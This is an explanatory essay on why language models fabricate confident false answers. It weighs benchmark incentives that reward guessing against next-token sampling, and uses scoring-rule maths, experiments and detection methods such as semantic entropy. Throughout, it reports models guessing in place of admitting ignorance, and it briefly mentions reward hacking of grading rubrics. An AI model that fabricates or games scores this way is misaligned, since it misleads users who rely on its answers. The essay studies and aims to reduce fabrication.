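# Why language models make up answers: rewarded guessing or next-token prediction

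## What a fabricated answer is and how two explanations account for it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek run on language models. These models sometimes give a specific, plausible and false answer, without any sign of doubt, when the honest reply would have been "I don't know". Most researchers call this hallucination, though fabrication is a plainer name.

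In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They told it to reply with the day and month if it knew, so it did not have to give a date. Over three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, none of them right. ChatGPT came closest, with the right university, Carnegie Mellon, and a year that was off by one. DeepSeek placed the degree at Harvard, and Llama, a model from Meta, placed it at MIT.

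Newer models also made up answers. For the peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots in November 2025, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude came up with an investment fund whose initials do not spell PGGB.

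There are two main explanations for why language models make up answers. On the incentive explanation, they do so because training and testing score a guess above declining to answer or admitting ignorance. On the text-modelling explanation, they do so because developers train them to produce text that resembles human writing, in which a date usually follows the words "was born on".

### How developers make a language model

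A language model handles text in tokens, short strings of characters that are sometimes whole words but often pieces of words. The name DEEPSEEK, for instance, may reach a model as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. This is probably part of why DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when Kalai and colleagues asked it ten times how many Ds the name contains.

The first stage of training is pretraining. Developers take a very large body of text and adjust the model's internal numbers until the model gives that text as high a probability as they can achieve, a procedure that statisticians call maximum likelihood. The model does this one token at a time. At every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

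p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Here p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. Nobody labels the sentences as true or false during training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a research summary for a general audience, notes that the model gets only positive examples of fluent language.

Pretraining produces a base model. A program generates text from it by sampling, which means drawing the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. A base model continues documents, and it treats a question as the beginning of a document like any other.

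In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on demonstrations of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on answers that a grader has marked right or wrong. The chatbots in the examples above had all gone through this stage, and reducing fabrication is often one of its goals.

Calibration means that probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. This doesn't require much skill. If it rains on 30% of days over the year, she can forecast 30% every morning. Likewise, a language model with no information about Kalai's birthday could give each day of the year a probability of 1/365 and be perfectly calibrated, yet almost every date sampled from it would be false. So a calibrated model can still fabricate answers, unless something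 makes it say "I don't know" when its probabilities are low. Kalai and colleagues argue that maximum likelihood pushes a base model towards calibration, while post-training can make it less calibrated.

### Errors, lies, confabulation and bullshit

People who complain about fabrication often say that the model "lied" or "made a mistake", but these are different charges. Suppose someone says, without hedging, "Kalai's birthday is 15 June," and this is false. Each row of the table below uses this same sentence and changes only what the speaker knows and wants.

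| The sentence is | What the speaker knows | What the speaker is after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| an honest error | He misread a record and believes the date is 15 June | Telling the truth |
| a strategic lie | He knows the real date in the autumn | Making the listener miss the party |
| a confabulation, in the clinical sense | His memory of the date is gone, but "15 June" comes to mind and feels like a memory | Telling the truth |
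| bullshit | He has no idea of the date and does not care | Passing for a close friend of Kalai's |
| an exam guess | He has no idea, and he is aware of it | The mark, in case 15 June happens to be right |

The listener hears the same words in all five cases. "Fabrication" refers to the words, so calling an answer a fabrication leaves open which of these speakers, if any, the model resembles.

The honest error is the easiest to explain. Someone who misread a record and now believes that a person's birthday is 15 June will give the same date tomorrow. Language models make this kind of error when they repeat a misconception that is common in their training text. A model that gives three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts seems to be making a different kind of error.

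A strategic lie requires more of the speaker than anything else in the table. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote in *On Bullshit* (2005): "It is impossible for someone to lie unless he thinks he knows the truth." A liar has what he takes to be the truth in mind and chooses a falsehood for its effect on the listener. Earlier writers feared this from an "oracle AI", a hypothetical and highly capable system that acts on the world only by answering questions. It is hard to see what DeepSeek-V3 would gain from hiding Kalai's birthday, and it gave different dates, which a careful liar would have avoided. The blogger Scott Alexander first meant to call his essay on the subject "Lies, Not Hallucinations". He changed the title to *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026) after friends persuaded him that a model which writes "John Smith" for a name it does not know has no better answer to give.

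The term "confabulation" comes from neurology and psychiatry. Some patients with damaged memory, for example in Korsakoff's syndrome, fill the gap with an invented story and believe it. The comparison with language models is useful because these patients don't intend to deceive. Machine-learning researchers often use the word more narrowly, for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that therefore vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it along these lines. The clinical sense doesn't require this variation, since a patient may hold to a single invented story for weeks. Kalai's three birthdays are confabulations in the machine-learning sense, whether or not the model has anything that could be called belief.

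Bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, is speech by someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call this attitude "alethic indifference", from the Greek word for truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply the term "bullshit" to language models. They argue that a program cannot care about truth and that its makers designed it to produce text that merely looks like a claim to truth.

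The label "bullshit" seems to fit only in part. A fabrication is false by definition, but bullshit can be true. Frankfurt's bullshitter also hides what he is really up to, and it would take a further argument to show that a text predictor does the same. Finally, calling a model indifferent to truth is a claim about its internal states. If those states track how likely its answer is to be right, then "indifferent" describes its output and perhaps not much more.

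### The incentive explanation

The incentive explanation compares a language model to the student guessing on an exam in the last row of the table. A wrong answer scores zero, the same as a blank, so the student may as well write something. Kalai and colleagues find that most popular tests of language models use binary grading, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Developers care about these scores when they choose training data, methods and which model to release. On this view, they end up over time with models that guess instead of abstaining, even outside tests.

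People grow up with the same exams but do not usually invent birthdays, and Alexander explains the difference by shame. He never wrote "John Smith" under a history question he couldn't answer, although it might have earned him about one extra point in his whole school career, because he would probably have looked like an idiot. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, while language models mostly face tests that penalise it.

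The rewarded-guessing explanation assumes very little about the technology. It requires a score that ranks an abstention no higher than a wrong answer, a process that makes the system's behaviour follow the score, and some questions that the system cannot answer with certainty. It does not depend on text or neural networks, so it would also apply to a quiz machine that worked on entirely different principles. It applies to a model that searches the web before answering whenever the search finds nothing. The system does not even need to estimate its own chances of being right. If a company tests ten systems and keeps the one with the most correct answers, it will tend to keep one that guesses.

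Alexander extends the argument to pretraining. He describes all next-token prediction as guessing, with a reward for correct guesses and no penalty for wrong ones, so the model learns to always guess. This oversimplifies pretraining, which does penalize the model for placing probability on the wrong token. Abstention is not a separate option in pretraining either, since "I don't know" is another string of tokens, likely in some places and unlikely in others. The incentive explanation fits the later graded training and tests better.

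### The text-modelling explanation

The text-modelling explanation begins earlier, with the training text. Biographies, obituaries and encyclopedia entries contain many sentences of the form "X was born on" followed by a date. A model that fits this text well reliably learns that a date belongs there, because the pattern is so common. But the training text may contain little or nothing about Adam Kalai's date of birth, and then the best the model can do is spread its probability over many dates. Sampling picks one of them, and the resulting sentence is worded as confidently as those in the obituaries.

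A model can make up answers even if its training text contains no falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues assume a finite, error-free body of text that can include many abstentions, and still derive that a model can fabricate answers about facts the text does not settle. The model also doesn't need a goal, a reward for answering, or a preference for answering over abstaining to do this.

The next-token prediction explanation assumes more about the technology than the incentive explanation does. It assumes that the developers fitted the model to human text by maximum likelihood and produced the output by sampling or something close to it, and that the text covers the relevant fact thinly or not at all. It also assumes that the people who wrote the text mostly knew what they were writing about. An obituary writer who has not found the date of birth leaves the sentence out, so the text contains few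 examples of a writer reaching that point in a sentence and admitting they don't know.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about systems that meet the assumptions of only one. If the text-modelling explanation is right, a base model that nobody has ever graded should fabricate. The incentive explanation implies that even a quiz machine that has never processed human text should learn to guess if its makers grade its answers 1 or 0. Both explanations could be right, and Kalai and colleagues combine them. In their account, fabrication originates in pretraining and survives post-training because the tests reward it.

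### A position in between

Kalai and colleagues also take a position between the two. In the 2025 preprint they argue that a model can be expected to make false statements because it estimates a probability distribution over texts from a limited sample, whether or not it works token by token and whatever kind of network it uses. They warn against putting fabrication down to "autocomplete", the idea that a model produces an unfortunate opening such as "Adam Kalai was born on" and then has to finish the sentence somehow. Statistically, they write, producing one word at a time matters no more in a model than in a human speaker.

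OpenAI illustrates the point with photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, given enough labelled pictures. But if the labels were the animals' birthdays, it would keep making errors no matter how advanced it was, because nothing in a picture shows what day the animal was born.

The paper limits this claim to systems that are good estimates of how people write. A program that always replies "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that answers only what it can with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and declines everything else. But neither program is a good estimate of how people write.

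The 2026 version uses the term "next-word pretraining" where the preprint stressed the general case. The central theorem is the same in both, so this looks like a change of emphasis, but the difference matters. If we know only that a system estimates a distribution, we can derive that it will make errors and roughly which facts they will concern. To explain why the errors sound like an encyclopedia, we also need to know that the distribution it was estimating was that of human text.

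### What an explanation has to cover

There are seven observations about fabrication against which to test these views:

1. The model gives an answer when it could have abstained.
2. The answer is specific, and its tone carries no hedge.
3. Fabrications concentrate on facts that the training text mentions rarely.
4. The model often gives a different answer when someone repeats the question.
5. Base models fabricate, before any post-training.
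6. Models go on fabricating when the user tells them to answer only if they are sure.
7. The model's internal states show signs of uncertainty that do not appear in its answer.

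## How grading that gives nothing for "I don't know" rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts L points for a wrong answer. If a test-taker's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

points, while abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore pays when p is greater than (1 − p) × L, which is the same as

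p > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the test-taker should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, it should be at least 75% sure, and if a wrong answer loses 9 points, at least 90%. With no deduction, a guess never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right.

A test can set the same threshold without deducting anything, by giving partial credit for "I don't know". An exam that gives 75% credit for abstaining rewards the same behaviour as one that deducts 3 points for an error. Kalai and colleagues use both versions in the 2026 paper and trace the idea of penalising errors to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow studied pattern-recognition machines that may reject an input instead of classifying it. The best such machine rejects an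 input when the probability that its best guess is correct falls below a threshold, which depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection.

Kalai and colleagues prove that under binary grading, where L is zero, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. The proof assumes that the test-taker has a finite list of possible answers and knows the grader will accept at least one. The probabilities of acceptance must then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero. The proof leaves out questions with no acceptable answer, such as a request for the name of the first king of Switzerland, where guessing and abstaining both score zero.

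Binary grading also favours exact answers over vague ones. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a student who bluffs with "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". If the grader wants a date, only an exact answer can earn the point, even when a vague one better reflects what the student knows.

### Two models and a thousand questions

On a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, model A answers 600 correctly and abstains on the other 400. Model B gives the same 600 correct answers but guesses on the other 400 and gets 10% of those right. So B has 640 right answers and 360 wrong ones.

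| Points deducted per error | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 600 | 640 |
| 1 | 600 | 280 |
| 3 | 600 | −440 |
| 9 | 600 | −2,600 |

B scores higher on accuracy, but it scores far lower if each error loses as many points as a correct answer gains. B's lead disappears when the deduction is one ninth of a point per error, because its 360 errors then cancel the 40 points from its lucky guesses.

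Model A may abstain too often, though. Suppose that on 50 of its 400 unknown questions, its best guess has a 60% chance of being right. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, a model that answered those 50 and abstained on the other 350 would score 610 points on average, more than A or B. To do this, it would have to distinguish its more reliable guesses from its less reliable ones.

Two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, come close to A and B. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first gave the models each question alone, then added an instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

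| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without an instruction to guess, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it makes more than three times as many errors. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is more accurate. It answered about 62 more questions per hundred than before and got about 6 more right, so a little under one in ten of its extra answers were correct. That is close to the rate for model B's guesses in the invented example. If each error lost a point, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 points per hundred questions without the instruction, and o4-mini about −56.

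### From the scoring rule to the models

The arithmetic tells us what a test-taker should do to score well. It doesn't yet tell us why chatbots make things up. For that, the incentive explanation needs three claims about how people build and test language models:

1. Most of the tests that people use to compare language models have binary grading.
2. Developers train their models on such grades, or choose between models by them.
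3. The models are often unsure of the answer.

If all three hold, developers should end up with models that guess when they are unsure.

The evidence on grading comes mainly from a review of benchmarks in the 2026 paper. In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues looked at four prominent leaderboards: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench (software problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of fields). Nine of the ten tests used by these leaderboards give practically no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Even there, abstaining may score lower than a flawed answer, because a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

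Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error does not measure fabrication. A model that always gave a false answer and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

Ten tests is a small sample, and two of the paper's authors chose it. They note that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the same tests when releasing models, so the choice does not look unusual. But HELM contains hundreds of tests, and some of them accept "I don't know". One of these, a test of social bias, includes a question about which of two people who ran away probably planted a bomb. The model is given only their religions, so the correct answer is that there is no way to tell.

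Another problem is that several of the ten tests consist of mathematics, programming or following instructions. Binary grading on a programming test rewards a model for submitting a doubtful bug fix. To explain invented birthdays the same way, we have to assume that a habit of always answering carries over from one kind of question to another. This may well be true, but the review of benchmarks provides no evidence either way.

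Some tests penalise errors. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026) uses HealthBench, a medical test in which physicians wrote criteria for adding and subtracting points on each item. The physicians meant the adversarial items to penalise confident clinical guidance where a refusal or a clarifying question would be safer. xAI's Grok 3 scored −10.3% on these items and DeepSeek R1 −8.4%.

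Penalties for wrong answers have become somewhat more common since the review of June 2025. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives a "net score", which counts a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, publishes a hallucination rate alongside accuracy on its test AA-Omniscience. The website Live in the Future reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had set the accuracy record on that test, at 57%, with a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. However, penalties do not yet seem standard on the main leaderboards. In August 2026, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) still recommended that public leaderboards adopt them.

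Developers advertise these scores, but it is harder to show that they build their models to suit them. Google used accuracy on SimpleQA as a headline figure when it announced Gemini 3, although SimpleQA's creators had not intended it to be used that way. Kalai and colleagues state that developers in effect optimise the scores throughout their work. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so they have probably seen this happen, but the paper documents no decision to do so. In OpenAI's summary of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues are more guarded and concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

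Grades can also shape a model more directly, when developers use them as the reward in post-training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks at checklists, or rubrics, that a grader applies to each answer during training. Across 12,956 checklist items for 500 prompts, items that reward an answer for containing something carry 90.2% of the weight, and items that reward it for avoiding something carry 8.6%. "I don't know" contains very little, so it would score badly on most of these checklists. This differs somewhat from binary grading because an answer can earn part of the points, but it similarly rewards an unsure model for attempting an answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

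### Does searching for the answer help?

The easiest claim to support is that models are often unsure of the answer. When Kalai and colleagues wrote their review, no model had reached 30% on Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues argue that some questions will stay unanswerable even as models learn more and search the web before they answer, such as a question about the birthday of someone who has never published it.

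Do Rosario and colleagues tested three commercial products that search a collection of documents and answer from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. They gave all three the same 1,000 documents and asked 1,000 questions, three times each. Without telling the products how they would be scored, the researchers gave 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted 4 for a wrong one, so a product should have answered only when its answer had at least an 80% chance of being right.

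A model without retrieval answered about 55% of the questions wrongly, compared with 2–3% for the three products that used it. The products differed mainly in how often they declined to answer.

| Product | Accuracy | Abstained | Score at −1 | Score at −4 | Score at −9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
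| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

Gemini's product comes first on accuracy and last when the penalty for an error is 9 points. Part of this fall comes from an unusual scoring decision. Do Rosario and colleagues counted every answer to 18 of the questions as an error, even a correct one, because the documents did not contain the answer. Gemini's product answered these questions in 53 of 54 trials and was right in 33. With credit for those 33, it scores about 0.70 at the highest penalty, ahead of CustomGPT.ai but still behind OpenAI. Whether it deserves the credit depends on what the customer wants. A law firm asking about its own contracts does not want an answer from the model's general knowledge, but someone asking a trivia question probably doesn't mind.

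Employees of CustomGPT.ai wrote the study and disclosed their affiliation. Their company's product did not win. They found out afterwards that the Gemini and OpenAI products had been instructed to decline when the documents lacked an answer, but CustomGPT.ai's had not. Despite this instruction, Gemini's product hardly ever declined.

### Telling the models how they will be scored

On most tests, the model can't see the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues propose writing it into the question, which they call an open rubric. For example, a question might end with a note that abstaining earns 75% credit. A model could then guess when the scoring rule rewards guessing and abstain otherwise, as students do.

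They tried this out by imagining a developer deciding whether to adopt a simple consistency check that reduces fabrication. The model answers the same question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; otherwise, it says "I don't know". The idea is that a model making up an answer will often make up a different one the second time.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations* reports running this check in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. (The notes to the paper's code list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) Another OpenAI model graded the answers. The models saw only the question in one condition and also saw the scoring rule in the other, with thresholds corresponding to deductions of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. In each cell below, the first number is the average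 score without the check and the second is the average score with it.

| Model | Rule hidden, L = 0 | Rule hidden, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
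| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the rule is hidden and wrong answers lose no points, the score is ordinary accuracy, and the consistency check lowers it for every model. But the check also cut the share of wrong answers (the difference between the first two columns) from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from about 47% to 15% for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a loss of 7 points for GPT-5 and 13 for Grok 4, and might well drop the check.

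When the models are told the scoring rule, the check improves every model's score at every penalty above zero. With no penalty, abstaining can't raise the score, so Kalai and colleagues used a different check, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. Every model's score improved there too, but because the check was different, not because the original one became harmless to accuracy once the models knew the rule. A developer would need a system that abstains under one instruction and picks the best guess under another.

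The results at higher penalties seem more surprising. With deductions of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, although each question included the scoring rule. Answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher, at zero. A negative score at a deduction of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right, although it should have answered only when it was more than 90% sure. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

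This fits the incentive explanation less neatly than the rest of the experiment does. If models guessed only because guessing scores well, a model that could read the new rule and judge its own chances should have stopped. Kalai and colleagues call the result overconfidence, meaning that the models overestimated their chances of being right. A model that is 95% sure of a false answer would give it at any deduction below 19 points, and no plausible exam would deduct that much. Alternatively, training may have made answering a habit that stating the rule in the question only partly overrides.

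### Announced rewards

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, also changed only the prompt. They required the model to state its confidence in its answer, told it the points for each outcome, and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. By the same arithmetic as before, the model should answer when it is more than 70% sure.

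After every abstention, Zong and colleagues made the model give its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer. On PopQA, a test with many questions about obscure subjects, GPT-5-mini answered 56% of the questions in the first round. It withheld about 64% of its wrong answers and about 19% of its right ones. Without the announced points, it answered 76% of the questions, and the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 36% to 43%.

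So describing a reward is enough to change how often a model guesses. But the model does not seem to calculate how sure it should be before answering. If the penalty for an error goes from 1 point to 100, the model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. Zong and colleagues tested this and found that GPT-5-mini responds far more to the reward for abstaining than to the size of the penalty. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, the largest improvement came from adding the five principles, perhaps because these models have learned more from text about honesty than from text about points.

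A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain reduced the share of PopQA questions that models answered, but by very different amounts. The share fell from 97% to 29% for GPT-5-mini, from 99.9% to 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and from 96% to 0.2% for Llama, which made Llama useless. All three models could abstain, but "uncertain" was too vague to guide them on when to do so.

None of this shows how the models came to guess, because the announced points were only words in the prompt and were not used to train the models. Experiments that change the reward during training test more directly how guessing develops.

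### Objections to blaming the benchmarks

Developers face much the same leaderboards, but their models differ greatly in how often they abstain. Judging by the scores in the open-rubric experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the SimpleQA questions when the scoring rule was hidden, compared with about 7% for GPT-5, 4% for Grok 4 and 1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.5's accuracy rose 9 points when told to guess, so Anthropic had released a model that scored 9 points lower than it could have on the ordinary test. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5-mini.

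The incentive explanation can still hold if leaderboards encourage all developers to reward guessing and some developers resist. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, for instance, rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This defence seems right to me, but it weakens the explanation. If a company can give up 9 points of accuracy and still sell its model, the pressure from leaderboards can't be overwhelming, and we would need to know how strong it is to say how much fabrication it explains.

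Users may also create pressure to guess. A chatbot that often says "I don't know" can be annoying, and its customers may leave for one that always has an answer. If so, new leaderboards would not help much, because customers would still reward guessing. This would still be an incentive explanation, but it would need a different remedy. What customers want also depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues remark that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for an elevator. No single penalty for wrong answers suits both cases, which is one reason they want the scoring rule included in the question.

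But people who talk to a chatbot rarely state a scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary tests, which don't state one either, have this advantage over open rubrics. A model could learn to abstain perfectly whenever a question mentions a penalty and still invent birthdays whenever it doesn't. Their scheme also counts every response as right, wrong or abstained, so it has no category for "I'd guess 15 June, but I'm not sure", which is often the most useful response.

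Nobody outside the companies has observed a developer choosing a model that guesses over a more cautious one because it scored higher. Kalai and colleagues infer that this happens, based on how the tests work and how much attention developers pay to them. The open-rubric experiment shows that a developer who judged models by accuracy would have a reason to reject the consistency check. Showing that any developer has rejected one for that reason would take a company's internal records.

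### How little the derivation assumes

These doubts are about companies and benchmarks, and they do not affect the derivation. The derivation does not depend on anything specific to language models, so it also applies to Chow's pattern-recognition machines.

Suppose an engineer in 1970 built a machine to read typed letters and judged it only by how many it got right. She would have no reason to let it reject a smudge, so it would report a letter for every one.

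## How a next-token predictor turns uncertainty into a definite answer

The engineer's machine reports a letter for every smudge because she scored it that way. A base model also gives dates of birth for people who hardly appear in its training text, even though nobody scores its answers. Much of this comes from how a program generates text from the model.

Suppose someone gives a base model the words "Adam Kalai was born on", and the program draws "15" as the next token. The model then receives "Adam Kalai was born on 15" and gives most of its probability to the names of months. It may have given "3" or "28" almost as much probability as "15", but the text doesn't show this. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, described the program as sampling from the distribution and throwing the rest away.

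### How pretraining penalises a poor forecast

During pretraining, nobody draws any tokens. The model processes real text, and at each position it incurs a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next:

loss = −log q(actual next token)

This penalty is called log loss, or cross-entropy. It is zero if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20*, Thomas (2025) uses natural logarithms to calculate a loss of about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, 2.30 for 0.1 and 4.61 for 0.01. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so minimising the total log loss is the same as maximising the probability of the whole text, which is called maximum likelihood.

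Log loss can score any forecast. Calvin University's *Calvin AI/ML Handout* (2026) applies it to a rating system that gave the Seahawks a 54.4% chance of winning the Super Bowl. They won, so the forecast's log loss was 0.877 bits (the unit for logarithms to base 2). If they had lost, it would have been 1.13 bits. A forecaster who was 99% sure of the Seahawks would have had a log loss of almost 0 bits after a win but 6.64 bits after a defeat.

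A forecaster can't lower her average penalty by exaggerating or by playing down what she knows. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. To see why log loss is one, suppose the possible outcomes have true probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and the forecaster reports q₁, q₂, …, qₙ. Her average loss is −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ. If she reported the true probabilities, it would be −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The extra cost of her report is the difference:

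−Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

For any positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only when x is 1. The extra cost is therefore at least

−Σ pᵢ (qᵢ / pᵢ − 1) = Σ pᵢ − Σ qᵢ = 1 − 1 = 0

It is exactly zero only if every qᵢ equals pᵢ. Any other report costs more on average.

For a language model, the true probabilities are how often each token would follow a given passage in text of the same kind. The model can only estimate them, since most long passages occur once, and its estimates may be poor. But making its predictions more certain than the evidence supports does not lower the expected penalty.

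### One likely birthday and 364 unlikely ones

Suppose a model puts the chance that a little-known poet was born on 3 October at 10%, and the chance for each of the other 364 days at about 0.25%. Suppose it is also calibrated, so that when it gives probabilities like these for many people, the most probable date is right for one in ten of them.

If the program always picks the most probable date, it will be right 10% of the time. If it samples, it will draw the favourite date 10% of the time and be right in a tenth of those cases, which contributes 1%. It will draw some other date 90% of the time and be right in only about 0.25% of those cases, which adds another 0.2%. Sampling is therefore right about 1.2% of the time. In general, a calibrated model's sampled answers are right as often as the sum of its squared probabilities:

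0.1² + 364 × (0.9 / 364)² ≈ 0.012

The true chance of the favourite date is still 10%, but the model may now assign it a different probability, always splitting the remainder evenly among the other dates.

| Probability the model gives to the favourite date | Average log loss | Sampled answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.27% (all dates equal) | 5.90 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 5.63 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 6.00 | 5.1% |
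| 90% | 7.39 | 9.0% |
| 100% | infinite | 10% |

Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities reflect its real uncertainty. But binary grading favours the last row, where the model is certain of a date that is wrong nine times out of ten.

This gives us a way to tell the two explanations apart. A system that only maximised its score would answer "3 October" every time. Three answers sampled from the calibrated model would all be different dates about 97% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, which looks more like sampling than score-maximising.

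However, they are weak evidence. If the model gave no date a higher probability than the rest, a model that maximises its score would lose nothing by varying its answer. DeepSeek-V3 had also gone through post-training, so its probabilities may differ from a base model's. A better test would use questions on which the model clearly favours one answer but still often gives another.

### Temperature

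Most programs that sample from a language model have a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at zero the program always picks the most likely one, which researchers call greedy decoding.

If we treat each date as a single token, temperature has the following effect on the poet's birthday:

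| Temperature | Answers that name the favourite date | Answers that are right | Two attempts agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 8.2% | 67% |
| 1 | 10% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

A low temperature makes the text model behave like the score-maximiser. It improves accuracy here, but nine in ten answers are still false, and the model repeats the same false date every time it is asked. A user who asks twice to check would find the agreement reassuring. So a repeated answer doesn't show that the model has stored the fact, and varied answers are little evidence either way unless we know the temperature.

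Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, as many as it takes to reach a chosen total probability. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten used it to explain why models rarely get easy questions wrong by an unlucky draw. If the total is 95% and one answer has a probability of 99.9%, the program discards every other answer. For the poet's birthday, it would keep 345 of the 365 dates, so top-p does much less to prevent a wrong answer there than for the capital of France.

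### Using variation to detect fabrication

If fabricated answers vary and known ones don't, asking the same question several times should help expose fabrication. But a model can also vary its wording. "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" make the same claim in different tokens, so raw token probabilities don't separate uncertainty about phrasing from uncertainty about the fact.

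Sebastian Farquhar and three colleagues at Oxford published a way round this in *Nature* in 2024. Their method samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups:

entropy = −Σ (share of group) × ln(share of group)

Farquhar and colleagues group a model's answers by meaning and measure the entropy across the groups, which they call semantic entropy. Ten differently worded answers that all name Paris form one group and have an entropy of zero, while ten different birthdays form ten groups and have an entropy of about 2.3. A high value suggests that the model is making up its answer.

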